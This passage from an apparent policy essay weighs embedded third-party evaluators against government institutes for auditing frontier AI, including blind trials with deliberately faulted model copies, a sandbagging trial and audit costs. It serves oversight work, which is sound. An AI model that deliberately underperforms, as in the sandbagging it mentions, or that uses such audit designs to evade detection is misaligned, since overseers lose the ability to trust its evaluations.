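Evaluators who work inside a company could see what a visitor would miss, such as how researchers choose a method, which searches failed, and whether anyone used a detector in training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to match this commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

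These commitments are voluntary, and their value depends on the terms. Evaluators may hesitate to report a serious problem if the company can dismiss them or if they need its permission to publish. Evaluators who work beside a company's researchers every day may also come to share their assumptions. A law could reduce these risks by letting a regulator appoint the evaluators and receive their reports directly.

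A government institute would be more independent and could compare several companies using the same tests. But it might struggle to hire people with the necessary skills. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, and Orgad and colleagues note that interpretability tools require deep knowledge of model internals and specialised software.

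An institute can run a blind trial without matching the companies' interpretability research. It has to train copies of the model with known faults, keep secret which copies have them, and count the results while the developer operates the probe. Britain's AI Security Institute has already helped to run a trial like this on sandbagging. An institute would still need access to the model to make the copies, either on the developer's servers or through embedded evaluators. With both, the evaluators could observe how the developer built its method and the institute could measure how well it worked.

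Cost is the hardest objection to answer. Barez and colleagues warn that their full evaluation could be prohibitively expensive for large studies, and Lan and colleagues say the same of exhaustive testing on frontier models. In the British game, auditors had 240 hours for five models. At that rate, 80 copies would take 3,840 hours, or about two years of one person's work. A fixed probe would take far less time because a computer can run it on every copy, but someone would still have to train the copies and investigate the alarms.

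A cursory audit that almost any report could pass would be worse than no audit if it gave the public false confidence. Casper and colleagues associate this danger with poor audits in general. Regulators could instead require the full procedure only for findings that a developer uses to justify a release. Developers could include other interpretability results in the report as research, with a statement that nobody has measured the method's miss rate.
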